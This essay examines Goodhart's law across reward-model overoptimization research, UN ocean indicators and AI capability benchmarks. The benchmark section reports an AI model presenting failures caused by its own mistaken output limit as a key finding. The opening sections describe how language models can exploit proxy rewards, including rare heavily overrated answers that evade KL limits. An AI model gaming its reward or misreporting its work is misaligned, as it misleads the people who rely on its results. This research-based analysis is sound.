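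Gao and colleagues interpret their curves using Manheim and Garrabrant's categories. Normally distributed errors alone would have made the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but never fall. The fall must come from errors with a different distribution or from another mechanism, and the team mainly suspects the extremal mechanism. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. The team did not expect adversarial effects because its language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, an assumption that is much less safe for the models of 2026.

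One riddle in the paper's appendix shows variation that isn't visible in the averages. The language model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge". Among 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score than the sponge and a much lower gold score. Among 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge, though most people would disagree. The gold model was also a proxy for human judgement, so the experiment measured how far one model drifts from another, and any gap between the gold model and people is additional.

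### What later work changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall with some newer training methods, which learn directly from preference data without a separate reward model. The gold standard was another model's verdicts. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, but so did a plain quadratic in d, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the fact that it turns down.

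Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether developers can prevent the fall by keeping the KL divergence from the original model small. If the errors in the reward are light-tailed and independent of true quality, relaxing the limit can make true quality arbitrarily high. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a language model can earn an enormous average reward while staying very close to the original and being no more useful. It only has to give an extremely overrated answer very rarely, which hardly changes the probabilities and so keeps the KL divergence within the limit.

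Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized. Most of the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for inputs that one of the models would greatly overrate. The best they found would have raised the average reward by about 0.03, but would have required a very large KL divergence. These results are reassuring about those two models, but the team measured the tails of the rewards rather than of the errors, and warns that future sources of reward could be heavy-tailed.

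Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the result. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the achievable improvement grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL divergence allowed and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They tested this rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the rule explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. It implies that going from a thousand comparisons to a million increases the improvement the data can support by only about 40 per cent. Developers who optimise harder than their data can support gain nothing and risk making the model worse.

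Aouad and colleagues also cite several studies in which developers reduced the damage by combining reward models or by giving lower scores to answers whose reward estimates were uncertain.

### Telling a Goodhart effect from other failures

Gao and colleagues could identify a Goodhart effect because they controlled the optimization pressure and had a gold score at every step. Outside a laboratory, people usually see only a disappointing number, which at least four other failures can also produce. The table gives a test for each.

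| Failure | What to check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Goodhart effect | Proxy against direct observation, before and after people began to optimise it | They agreed before and agree less now, most of all where the stakes are highest |
| Invalid from the start | Proxy against direct observation, from before anyone optimised it | They never agreed |
| Too noisy | Repeated measurements while the target stays the same | The results differ by more than the change people want to detect |
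| Streetlight effect | Effort spent on the measured and unmeasured parts of the target | Effort goes where measurement is easy, and the proxy is still accurate for that part |
| Nobody acts on it | Decisions that would change if the figure doubled | There are none |

The link between a proxy and its target can weaken for reasons other than pressure, so a comparison group helps to identify a Goodhart effect. If a government pays for clean beaches in only one province, and beach counts stop matching offshore trawls there but not in neighbouring provinces, the payments are the likely cause. The direction of the error is another clue, since people under pressure push a number towards the result they want. The jump in Ghana's recorded litter density, for example, is unlikely to have come from a government trying to look good.

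Noise is the easiest failure to repair. A fall of 10 per cent means little on one beach whose count varies by 30 per cent from year to year. Averaged over 72 beaches that vary independently, the same fall is twice the standard error of the change, which is roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance. More surveys don't correct a proxy that measures the wrong thing. Campbell credits psychologists with insisting on this difference between "variable error", which averages out, and "constant error", which doesn't.

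The streetlight effect takes its name from an old joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a lamp post because the light is better there. It can occur without rewards or deceit. Researchers study surface plastic because nets can reach it, and their figures for surface plastic may be sound even while the seabed goes unexamined. In practice, the boundary between the streetlight effect and a Goodhart effect can blur. Campbell describes an employment office whose staff concentrated on the easiest cases after it began rating them by how many people they placed in jobs. The placements were real, but the number no longer measured how well the office helped those who most needed it. Timing can often distinguish the two effects, because a reward cannot have caused an imbalance in effort that existed before it was introduced.

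An indicator that nobody acts on is safe from Goodhart's law and may be very accurate, but it also does no good. Campbell compares votes in Chicago with the city's census. Officials guarded the vote with elaborate precautions and the census with hardly any, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs and money depended on votes, while until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions.

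### Is modelled plastic density a case of Goodhart's law?

Governments could manipulate the modelled figures for marine plastic by revising their waste statistics downwards, but their motive for doing so is less clear. Target 14.1 sets no threshold to pass or fail and ties no money to the figure. Governments also had no opportunity in the version that Chassignet and colleagues published, because it kept the waste inputs fixed for the whole simulated decade.

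Because its inputs are fixed, the series also cannot reflect improvements in waste management, so it was never a valid measure of progress. It may still be useful for tracing where litter drifts, since validity depends on what someone uses a number for.

The simulation's main error is constant, in Campbell's sense, rather than noise. The model contains very little randomness, so running it again with the same currents and waste data would give almost the same answer, and that consistency could easily be mistaken for accuracy.

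The choice of what to measure shows signs of a streetlight effect. Most of the regional seas programmes that UNEP compared in 2018 monitored beaches, and few monitored the water or the seabed, which are harder to reach. Pressure to report good results on the plastic indicator is unlikely to explain the imbalance, because the indicator had no agreed method then.

It is harder to say whether anyone acts on the modelled figures. The UN's extended reports for 2024 to 2026 contain no plastic figure, though some ministry may have used the modelled series directly. To find out, someone would have to ask officials which budget or law would have been different if their country's figure had been twice as high.

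A mild Goodhart effect probably did occur among the modellers rather than the governments. They chose the decay rate with observations in mind, then reported a close match in the Great Pacific Garbage Patch. Agreement with observations is a proxy for a model's accuracy, and it becomes a weaker proxy once modellers adjust the model to improve that agreement. This is a form of overfitting, which Gao and colleagues treat as a special case of Goodhart's law.

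On present evidence, Goodhart's law does not explain the failings of the modelled series as a measure of progress. That could change quickly if a donor began paying governments for lower modelled figures. Repeated downward revisions to mismanaged waste in the countries that stood to gain, with no matching fall in the litter surveyors find along their rivers, would be a sign that it had.

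## Whether SDG 14 rewards what is easy to count

A common complaint about global goals is that they reward what is easy to count. Applied to SDG 14, this complaint assumes that easily counted quantities become indicators, that governments direct their effort at those indicators, and that this effort displaces work on the target. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, statisticians could choose an easy measure that every government ignores, or governments could work hard on an easy measure that serves the target well.

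### What the ten indicators record

| Target | Indicator | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| 14.1 Reduce marine pollution | Coastal eutrophication index; plastic debris density | Ocean condition |
| 14.2 Manage and protect ecosystems | Countries using ecosystem-based approaches | Countries |
| 14.3 Minimise the impacts of acidification | Average marine acidity | Ocean condition |
| 14.4 End overfishing | Share of fish stocks at sustainable levels | Ocean condition |
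| 14.5 Conserve 10 per cent of marine areas | Protected-area coverage | Area |
| 14.6 End harmful fishing subsidies | Implementation of agreements against illegal fishing | Laws |
| 14.7 Increase poorer and island states' income from the sea | Sustainable fisheries as a share of GDP | Economic value |
| 14.a Increase marine research and share technology | Marine technology's share of research budgets | Budgets |
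| 14.b Give small-scale fishers access to resources and markets | Legal protection of their access rights | Laws |
| 14.c Implement the law of the sea | Countries making progress on ocean treaties | Countries |

Only three of SDG 14's ten indicators describe the condition of the ocean, and two of those are borderline. The pollution indicator counts as one of the three because of its subject, but UNEP's global figures for it come largely from data on land. The fish indicator relies on scientists' estimates, since nobody can count a whole stock. In 2021, 64.5 per cent of 2,570 assessed stocks were at sustainable levels, according to the UN Statistics Division. The share rises to 77.2 per cent when stocks are weighted by the size of the catch, because the most productive and valuable species tend to be in better condition.

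Sustainable fisheries as a share of GDP is also hard to classify. It falls when fish stocks decline, so it partly reflects the state of the sea, but it also falls when the rest of the economy grows faster than fisheries. Between 2021 and 2023 the global figure dropped from 0.087 to 0.081 per cent, although the value of fisheries and aquaculture rose from $170 billion to $175 billion in the countries that reported. The UN Statistics Division attributes the drop partly to faster growth in sectors such as tourism. Target 14.7 lists tourism among the ways to increase island states' income from the sea, so an island that built up a sustainable diving industry would advance the target but lower its score on the indicator.

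Seven indicators don't describe the ocean, but this is weaker evidence that SDG 14 rewards what is easy to count than it seems, because several of the targets are about actions. A count of countries that ratify and implement treaties is a reasonable measure of a target about implementing international law. Target 14.5 is defined as an area, at least 10 per cent of the sea, so diplomats chose the easy quantity before statisticians chose an indicator.

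The clearest mismatch is in target 14.6. It is meant to end harmful fishing subsidies, which cost taxpayers $22 billion a year according to the UN Statistics Division, but its indicator measures how far governments implement agreements against illegal fishing. A government could implement all of them and still subsidize fuel for a legal fleet that is far too large.

### How much ease of counting mattered

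Ease of counting did not decide the list of SDG 14 indicators, because the list includes plastic, which had no agreed method at the time. Some indicators that sound like simple bookkeeping are also hard to calculate. Ten years after the first assessment of marine research budgets, many countries still can't identify the data needed to calculate their total research spending. Belgium's reported share for marine research rose from 0.37 to 1.56 per cent between 2013 and 2023, but the UN Statistics Division links the rise to a change in how Belgium calculated the share.

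Ease mattered more once the list existed, because the 2025 review accepted new indicators only if many countries already had the data.

The subsidy mismatch may be due more to politics than to the difficulty of measurement. The IAEG-SDGs names subsidies in general as a subject on which governments may deliberately withhold data "to manage public narratives". An indicator can be convenient for governments because the alternative would embarrass them, even when the alternative would be no harder to count.

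### How coverage passed 10 per cent

Protected areas are the strongest example of SDG 14 rewarding what is easy to count, because coverage is a simple number and governments have plainly worked to raise it. By April 2026 they had officially protected or conserved 10.01 per cent of the ocean, six years after the 2020 deadline.

In 2002 the Convention on Biological Diversity, the main international treaty on nature, called for effective conservation of 10 per cent of each of the world's ecoregions by 2010. After governments missed that target, they adopted the Aichi targets, which asked for 10 per cent of marine and coastal areas overall by 2020. SDG target 14.5 repeats that figure and deadline. Protecting 10 per cent of every ecoregion is much harder than protecting 10 per cent in total, because the total can come from wherever protection is easiest.

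Most of the coverage came from a few very large marine protected areas. *Stakeholder perspectives on large-scale marine protected areas* counts more than twenty areas of over 100,000 square kilometres established since 2006, which make up over 70 per cent of the global total. *Reinventing residual reserves in the sea* (Devillers, Pressey and colleagues, 2015) cites a projection that such areas could bring the date for reaching 10 per cent coverage forward from 2054 to 2025. That date was off by only about a year.

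Marine protected area coverage rose from 2.3 per cent in 2011 to 7.91 per cent in 2020, according to *The Aichi Biodiversity Targets*, a review of what those targets achieved for the sea. This fits the premise that people put more effort into what indicators measure, but it doesn't show that SDG 14 led to any of that effort, since the earlier treaty already had the same 10 per cent target. Conservation groups were also campaigning for large reserves, and some governments might have created them without a global target.

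The protected areas in this total are very unevenly distributed. Only 1.66 per cent of the ocean beyond national waters is protected, which implies that roughly a quarter of national waters are. The gap has a legal cause as well as a political one, because until January 2026 no general treaty provided for creating protected areas on the high seas. The new agreement had 89 parties by June, and they will first meet in January 2027.

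A second measure under target 14.5 is closer to the target's purpose. It tracks how much of each marine key biodiversity area, a site that matters globally for the survival of species and ecosystems, lies within a protected or conserved area. The average is 47 per cent. However, countries have probably identified only about half of their key biodiversity areas, including those on land, and identifying more can lower the score. If a country fully protects five of its ten known sites and leaves the other five unprotected, it scores 50 per cent. If its scientists then identify ten more unprotected sites, the score falls to 25 per cent, so a government that cared only about the score would stop looking for new sites.

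### What the coverage protects

The official database has to include every protected area that a government designates, even if no rules are in force there. Pike, MacCarthy and colleagues (2024), in *Ocean protection quality is lagging behind quantity*, assessed the 100 largest areas, which made up 89 per cent of global coverage in February 2023. They divided these into 203 zones and checked whether protection had begun. Where it had, they rated seven kinds of activity, including mining, fishing and anchoring, and based the zone's level of protection on the most damaging one. Outside experts who knew the areas reviewed 81 per cent of the ratings.

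| Finding | Share of the area assessed (%) | Share of the global ocean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Protection not yet implemented | 25.4 | 1.9 |
| Activities incompatible with conservation | 36.9 | 2.7 |
| Lightly protected | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Fully or highly protected | 35.7 | 2.6 |

So these areas gave strong protection to 2.6 per cent of the ocean when the official figure was 8.2 per cent. The "incompatible" row depends on a strict definition. Pike and colleagues followed guidance that any industrial extraction rules out conservation, which puts a carefully managed tuna fishery in the same class as a seabed mine. They also call for more research on the effects of industrial fishing in remote waters. But even if every area with rules in force were accepted, a quarter of the coverage would still have to be excluded.

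A marine reserve's location matters as much as its rules. Devillers and colleagues call a reserve "residual" if it covers water that people had little interest in exploiting. In the largest protected areas for which they had data, annual catches before protection averaged 8 to 171 kilograms per square kilometre, compared with a world average of 278. In the network that Australia announced in 2012, earlier catches were 5.6 to 13.9 times lower inside the new areas than in the waters left open to fishing. Only 3.1 per cent of the Australian continental shelf, where most exploitation happens, was closed to fishing, compared with 20 per cent of the deep abyssal plain.

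The bias towards protecting unwanted water is older than SDG 14, so the SDG indicator can't have caused it. Devillers and colleagues blame the habit of measuring success in square kilometres, together with governments' wish to avoid conflict with industry. They describe one exception, Australia's 2004 rezoning of the Great Barrier Reef, where the result was much less biased. Planners still had numerical targets, but they had to protect a minimum percentage of each of 70 small regions, which was harder to do using only unwanted water.

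However, Davies, Maxwell and colleagues (2017), in *Large marine protected areas represent biodiversity now and under climate change*, found that cumulative impacts were higher inside large protected areas than outside them. They also found that these areas include at least part of the range of 83 per cent of the 14,172 species they assessed. Cumulative impact is a broader measure than fish catches, so an area could score high on one and low on the other. The catch is the more relevant measure for a fishing ban.

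Two satellite studies in *Science* in July 2025 seem to disagree about whether protection keeps fishing boats out, largely because they sampled different kinds of protected area. In *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing in coastal marine protected areas*, Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues (2025) detected industrial fishing in 47 per cent of the coastal protected areas they studied, many of which allow it. Jennifer Raynor and colleagues studied only strongly protected areas, where industrial fishing is banned, and found nine times fewer fishing vessels per square kilometre there than in unprotected coastal waters, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Satellites show that strictly protected marine areas exclude industrial fishing*.

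Seguin and colleagues found that an area's size and remoteness explained the presence of vessels better than its management category did. Sara Orofino, one of Raynor's co-authors, says more research is needed to tell whether the bans keep vessels out or whether governments chose places where few vessels went anyway.

*Conservation benefits of a large marine protected area network that spans multiple ecosystems*, a study of 59 protected areas in California, reports that only the species people fish for had more biomass in the no-fishing areas. Other species had about the same inside and out. This suggests that the ban itself was working, since a good location should have helped all kinds of fish. How heavily people had fished a place before its protection was also among the features that best explained the results, so protecting places where people rarely fished may bring smaller gains.

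France shows how a government can expand its protected areas without changing much. Seguin and Mouillot write in *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored* that France claims to protect more than 33 per cent of its waters but effectively protects only 4 per cent. In June 2025 it announced strong protection, including a ban on bottom trawling, for 4 per cent of the waters around mainland France. Nearly all of that area is deep water where trawling was already illegal. Seguin also works with BLOOM, which campaigns against industrial fishing, but anyone can check the claim about deep water against a depth chart.

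### Whether coverage is a first step

Defenders of large reserves reply that a government has to draw a boundary before it can enforce one, and that protecting a place is cheaper before an industry depends on it. *Addressing Criticisms of Large-Scale Marine Protected Areas* reviews ten common objections and concludes that some are valid but none apply only to large areas. It presents large reserves as one part of a mixed portfolio that hedges against uncertainty. This is a decent argument, since fishing fleets have moved into the high seas within a single lifetime and water that nobody wants today may be in demand in 2050.

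If coverage is a first step, areas that exist only on paper should gain rules as they age. Some delays do look like work in progress. Pike and colleagues classed the Cook Islands' vast reserve as unimplemented because the government was still planning its zones after several years. Repeating their assessment of the same 100 areas in 2028 would show how many had since gained rules.

Another reply is that newer targets require quality as well as area. In 2022 governments agreed to protect 30 per cent of the ocean by 2030 in areas that are "effectively conserved and managed" and ecologically representative. But the earlier Aichi target also had conditions on management and representativeness, and *The Aichi Biodiversity Targets* concludes that progress on area seems to have resulted in less attention to them. This tentative finding is the closest thing to direct evidence that work on the area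 figure displaced work on the rest of the target. Pike and colleagues point out that the new target still has no indicator for biodiversity outcomes. Without one, the quality conditions could well get less attention again.

Governments will also be under more pressure to take the easy route. They have protected about 5 million square kilometres since 2024, and to reach 30 per cent by the end of 2030 they would have to add area at least four times as fast. Scientific criticism may not restrain them much. *Residual marine protected areas five years on*, a look back by Devillers and colleagues at the effects of their own study, reports that scientists took up the study widely but that its influence on policy and management was patchier.

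### More acidity stations, more acid water

Acidity monitoring has grown even faster than protected areas, from 178 stations in 2021 to 906 in 45 countries in 2026. Over the past 40 years the average pH of the ocean's surface has fallen from 8.11 to 8.04. Because the pH scale is logarithmic, this drop of 0.07 means about 17 per cent more hydrogen ions, which make water acidic.

The new monitoring stations have not slowed ocean acidification, and nobody expected them to. They are still progress, because acidity varies widely from place to place and a country can't protect its oyster beds from a change it hasn't detected. Target 14.3 also explicitly includes more scientific cooperation. The indicator is pH, not the number of stations, and no government can improve pH by installing sensors.

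Adding stations can even make the average misleading. Suppose the original 178 had an average pH of 8.05, and the 728 new ones are in naturally more acidic water with an average of 7.95. The overall average would drop to 7.97 without any change in the water, and that drop is larger than the real one over 40 years. Measuring a trend requires long records from the same stations, but only 13 countries have submitted more than a decade of data. Most have submitted between one and five years, and there are large gaps in coastal Asia, Africa and the open ocean outside the North Atlantic.

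Measurement starts to replace progress when officials report the amount of measuring as the result, or fund it with money that would otherwise go to solving the problem. Neither seems to be happening with ocean acidity. The UN Statistics Division reports the growth in monitoring stations alongside the fall in pH, and the money spent on a few hundred sensors would do little to lower carbon emissions if it were spent on that instead.

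### What happened with other global indicators

The Millennium Development Goals are the closest precedent. In *The Power of Numbers* (2014), Sakiko Fukuda-Parr, Alicia Ely Yamin and Joshua Greenstein drew on case studies from different fields and found that the goals' numerical targets mobilised support for some causes but diverted attention from important objectives that the numbers left out. In reproductive health, for example, the broad agenda governments agreed in Cairo in 1994 shrank largely to maternal health. Case studies can't show what would have happened without the goals, so these are evidence that the targets diverted attention, but they don't measure how much.

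The World Bank's Doing Business ranking, which compared business regulations across countries, failed in a different way, because pressure for a better rank changed the data without any reform of the regulations. The Bank ended the ranking in September 2021 after finding irregularities in the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions. According to an outside investigation, changes to China's data in the 2018 edition raised the country from 85th place to 78th. SDG 14 has been safer from this pressure, probably because the UN doesn't publish a ranking of countries' oceans that investors read.

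The best-documented pressure in the SDGs falls on statisticians. IAEG-SDGs found in a review that the demand for data often put "volume and compliance" ahead of quality and relevance to policy. This finding is about how countries produce statistics, not how they manage the sea, and the review does not measure how often the problem occurred.

The same review reports that policymakers in many countries still underuse the indicators, which is a problem for the premise that indicators attract effort. A good deal of the effort seems to go into filling the database, and much less into changing the conditions it describes. The IAEG-SDGs suggests accepting incomplete coverage if the remaining figures are better, but warns that countries could use this freedom to skip subjects on which they are doing badly.

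### The charge applied to plastic

For plastic, the claim that SDG 14 rewards what is easy to count is half right. The goal includes plastic even though it is hard to measure, but when countries had to decide which plastic to count, they mostly chose the plastic on beaches because it was easier.

There is little evidence that the indicator then led to much effort to reduce plastic. Ghana's plan to use its beach figures in coastal policy is a real but small effect. The UN's recent extended reports contain no plastic figure, so a government that ignored the indicator had little reason to worry about them.

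Displacement is the least supported premise. Showing it would require evidence that, for example, a ministry had moved money from rubbish collection to cleaning the beaches that surveyors visit. Nothing in the Ghanaian or Australian evidence suggests this. The finding about volume over quality fits plastic better, since modelled figures can fill the gaps that surveys leave.

The target for protected areas suggests how this could change. It had a percentage, a deadline and an easy way to meet both, while the plastic target has had only a deadline. If governments agreed to cut beach litter by 30 per cent by 2035, measured on a fixed list of beaches, they could easily meet the target by cleaning those beaches.

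## Proxy metrics for AI capabilities

An AI benchmark resembles a fixed list of survey beaches because everyone knows in advance what will be measured. A developer can raise the score by making the model more capable or by working on the benchmark questions in particular. Developers also have more reason to raise their scores than governments have had with marine plastic, because a high score helps sell a model. However, an evaluator who doubts a score can write new questions and retest the same model, whereas nobody can go back and survey a beach as it was in 2015.

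### What a capability score stands for

People use mathematics scores as a proxy for reasoning because an answer doesn't directly show the reasoning behind it. For example, a model asked for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 might group them into 50 pairs that each add up to 101, or it might repeat 5,050 because that famous example appears so often in its training data. Asking for the sum from 1 to 137 helps to distinguish the two, since far fewer texts contain the answer, 9,453. Even then, the model could be applying a memorised formula, and people disagree about whether that counts as reasoning.

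Research ability is even harder to measure, since it includes choosing a question, designing an experiment and noticing when something has gone wrong. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out for Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress. Astra set too low a limit on the length of the tested models' output, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Checking only whether the code ran would not have revealed the mistake.

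### The review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how well benchmark designers deal with this problem. They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, nearly all from 2024 or earlier. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a small language model narrowed them to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read those papers and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The experts recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, where its questions came from, how its designers scored the answers and what they claimed about the results.

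The review's eight recommendations correspond fairly closely to the failings it found:

| Recommendation | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | 78.2 per cent of papers gave a definition, but nearly half of the definitions were contested |
| Measure only that phenomenon | 21.1 per cent of benchmarks required an output format that can itself trip a model up |
| Choose representative questions | More than a quarter used at least some questions because they were readily available |
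| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | About four in ten reused existing material |
| Prepare for contamination | Models do worse on new questions written to resemble the GSM8K benchmark |
| Use statistics to compare models | 16.0 per cent reported uncertainty or ran a statistical test |
| Analyse the errors | GSM8K's designers did not |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | 53.4 per cent offered evidence for it |

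The lack of statistics is the easiest failing to quantify. If a model scores 80 per cent on 500 questions, and those questions are a random sample of the ones the test's designers could have written, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points. Another set of 500 could easily have given 77 or 83. A two-point lead over a rival on such a test is therefore weak evidence that the model is better, although companies often announce leads of that size.

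Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. More than a quarter used only tasks constructed for the test, such as reading invented conversations and answering questions about what the speakers believe. Constructed tasks can be useful for isolating a skill, but researchers then have to show that the skill carries over to real-world tasks.

Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, to be generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school maths, but they are less comfortable with treating it as a measure of logical reasoning in general. GSM8K also requires reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a model that misreads a question scores zero on it, as does one that reasons badly.

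The review's percentages are a bit rough. When two experts coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review, and it stops before 2025, when METR's time horizon and Humanity's Last Exam appeared.

### METR's time horizon

Percentand scores on different tests are hard to compare, so METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, looked for a unit that people already understand. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses human working time. It defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate.

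The team assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning, and timed people with relevant expertise on them. They then ran each AI model on the same tasks. Models tend to fail more often as the human time increases, so the team could fit a curve of success against time and find where it crosses 50 per cent. With t as the human time and h as the horizon, the standard curve can be written as:

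Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The exponent b sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's horizons for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as about 55 minutes at 50 per cent success and 20 minutes at 80 per cent. An 80 per cent chance means odds of 4 to 1, so (20/55)^b must equal 1/4, which makes b about 1.37. The second column of this table is calculated from that curve.

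| Human time | Success on METR's type of curve (%) | Success if failures strike at a constant rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 96 | 94 |
| 20 minutes | 80 | 78 |
| 55 minutes | 50 | 50 |
| 2 hours | 26 | 22 |
| 8 hours | 5 | 0.2 |

The third column follows *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which suggests that an AI agent may fail at a constant rate per minute that the task would take a human. Its chance of success then halves with every additional 55 minutes. The two curves are almost the same wherever the model has a decent chance of success, and would be hard to tell apart with 170 tasks, but at eight hours they differ by a factor of about 20. A time horizon is therefore fairly reliable in the middle of the range that METR tested, but outside it depends mostly on the choice of curve. If a new model succeeded at nearly every task in the set, its 50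 per cent point would lie beyond the longest tasks, where there are no results to fit.

A model with a horizon of 55 minutes fails half the time on tasks that take a person that long, so the figure also doesn't mean that the model can replace a person for 55 minutes. On the type of curve METR uses, a user who needed 99 per cent reliability could trust the model only with tasks that take a person about two minutes.

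#### What the horizon assumes

Time horizons use human time as a proxy for difficulty, but *Is there a half-life* points out that it is often a poor one. Models fail some questions about spatial reasoning or simple physics that people answer in seconds, and they quickly complete other tasks that would take people a very long time. The average over many software tasks can still be informative, but a time horizon is a poor guide to performance on a job made up of these exceptions.

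The measured time horizon also depends on which people are timed. *BRIDGE* (2026) notes that METR's human workers knew the relevant field but not the particular task or its background. An engineer who has maintained a program for years will fix a bug in it much faster than a skilled stranger. If the engineer needs a third of the time, a horizon of 110 minutes for strangers corresponds to about 37 minutes of the engineer's work.

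*BRIDGE* proposes estimating how hard each task is for AI models and converting that into human time, instead of collecting new human timings. This would be far cheaper for tasks that take days. But the human times would then depend on the relationship between AI difficulty and human time that they are supposed to check, much as modelled plastic density depends on waste statistics.

The standard curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for the AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using a larger set of 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated the shape of the relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly increases between about 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere rises roughly as METR assumed. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier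 than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted held-out results better than the standard one.

This is compatible with a real trend, but it means that some of the growth took little improvement as models passed through the flat stretch, and that later doublings took more than earlier ones.

Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024, and estimated OpenAI's o3's horizon at around 110 minutes. They extrapolate that within five years AI systems will be able to automate many software tasks that now take people a month. A working month is about 167 hours, or 91 times o3's horizon. Reaching it would take six and a half doublings, or just under four years at seven months each, which is within their five-year forecast.

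The forecast's arithmetic is less doubtful than its two assumptions, that the trend will continue and that the test tasks resemble real software work. Kwa and colleagues state the second assumption themselves. A benchmark task must be self-contained enough to score, while a month of real work usually involves other people and goals that change halfway through. Even if both assumptions hold, the forecast is for a 50% success rate.

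### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. A plain average wouldn't work, because developers rarely test every model on the same benchmarks, and a model tested only on easy ones would look brilliant. Epoch AI uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is:

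Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. Epoch estimates all three together from the known scores. Because some models were tested on the same benchmarks, their results can be linked on a single scale, so Epoch can compare two models even if they have no benchmark in common.

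Epoch gives two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but very different slopes. The last two rows apply the same formula to higher capabilities.

| Model's ECI | WeirdML, slope 0.08 (%) | ARC-AGI, slope 0.21 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39 | 25 |
| 150 | 59 | 72 |
| 169 | 87 | 99.3 |
| 174 | 91 | 99.8 |

ARC-AGI separates models well when their capability is close to the benchmark's difficulty, but it barely distinguishes stronger ones. Models with capability scores of 169 and 174 differ by only half a percentage point on it. The ranking of the leading models therefore depends on the hardest benchmarks, which are also the newest and have the fewest results.

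The scale has no natural zero or unit, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to them. According to Epoch AI, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched.

Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 in November 2026, according to that month's Epoch Brief, Epoch's newsletter. The previous high was GPT-6 Astra's 169. About a week later, GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record, Epoch reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Under the earlier conversion between scores and time horizons, Fable 5.2's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra would equal about one doubling of the time horizon, but that conversion may no longer hold.

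GPT-6 Astra's ECI value has changed since an earlier Epoch analysis, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee), put it at 166. Epoch refits the whole index when new results come in, so a model's value can change even if nobody has tested it again. New scores for Astra could also explain the change. Anyone comparing ECI values should therefore take them from the same edition, just as anyone comparing modelled plastic figures has to check which waste data went into them.

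The formula assumes that one number is enough to describe a model, but Lee's breakdown shows differences between fields that this number hides. Although Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by two points on the general index and set a record of 170 in mathematics, it scored 164 in software engineering to Fable's 167. A company using the general index to choose a model for programming would have picked the one that scored lower at it. Epoch acknowledges that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI despite being very good in its field.

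Someone also has to choose the benchmarks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) chose differently for the 206 professional tasks in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They left out fields such as government and real estate because they considered a frontier model too expensive for most of that work, and they included chip design and quantitative trading. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but they still call it bad at software engineering. The results of two separately designed suites agree on this family of models, which is reassuring.

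### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields, because existing tests were becoming too easy for models. The best score on the full set was 8 per cent in the benchmark's paper (Phan et al., January 2025). By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 53 per cent, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently. Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 per cent in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

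The exam's starting score of 8 per cent was low partly because of how its questions were chosen. The makers tried candidate questions on leading models and rejected the ones that the models got right. If those models could already answer half of the questions that experts proposed, that half was left out. The rise to 74 per cent in under two years therefore doesn't mean that the models' expert knowledge grew by the same amount.

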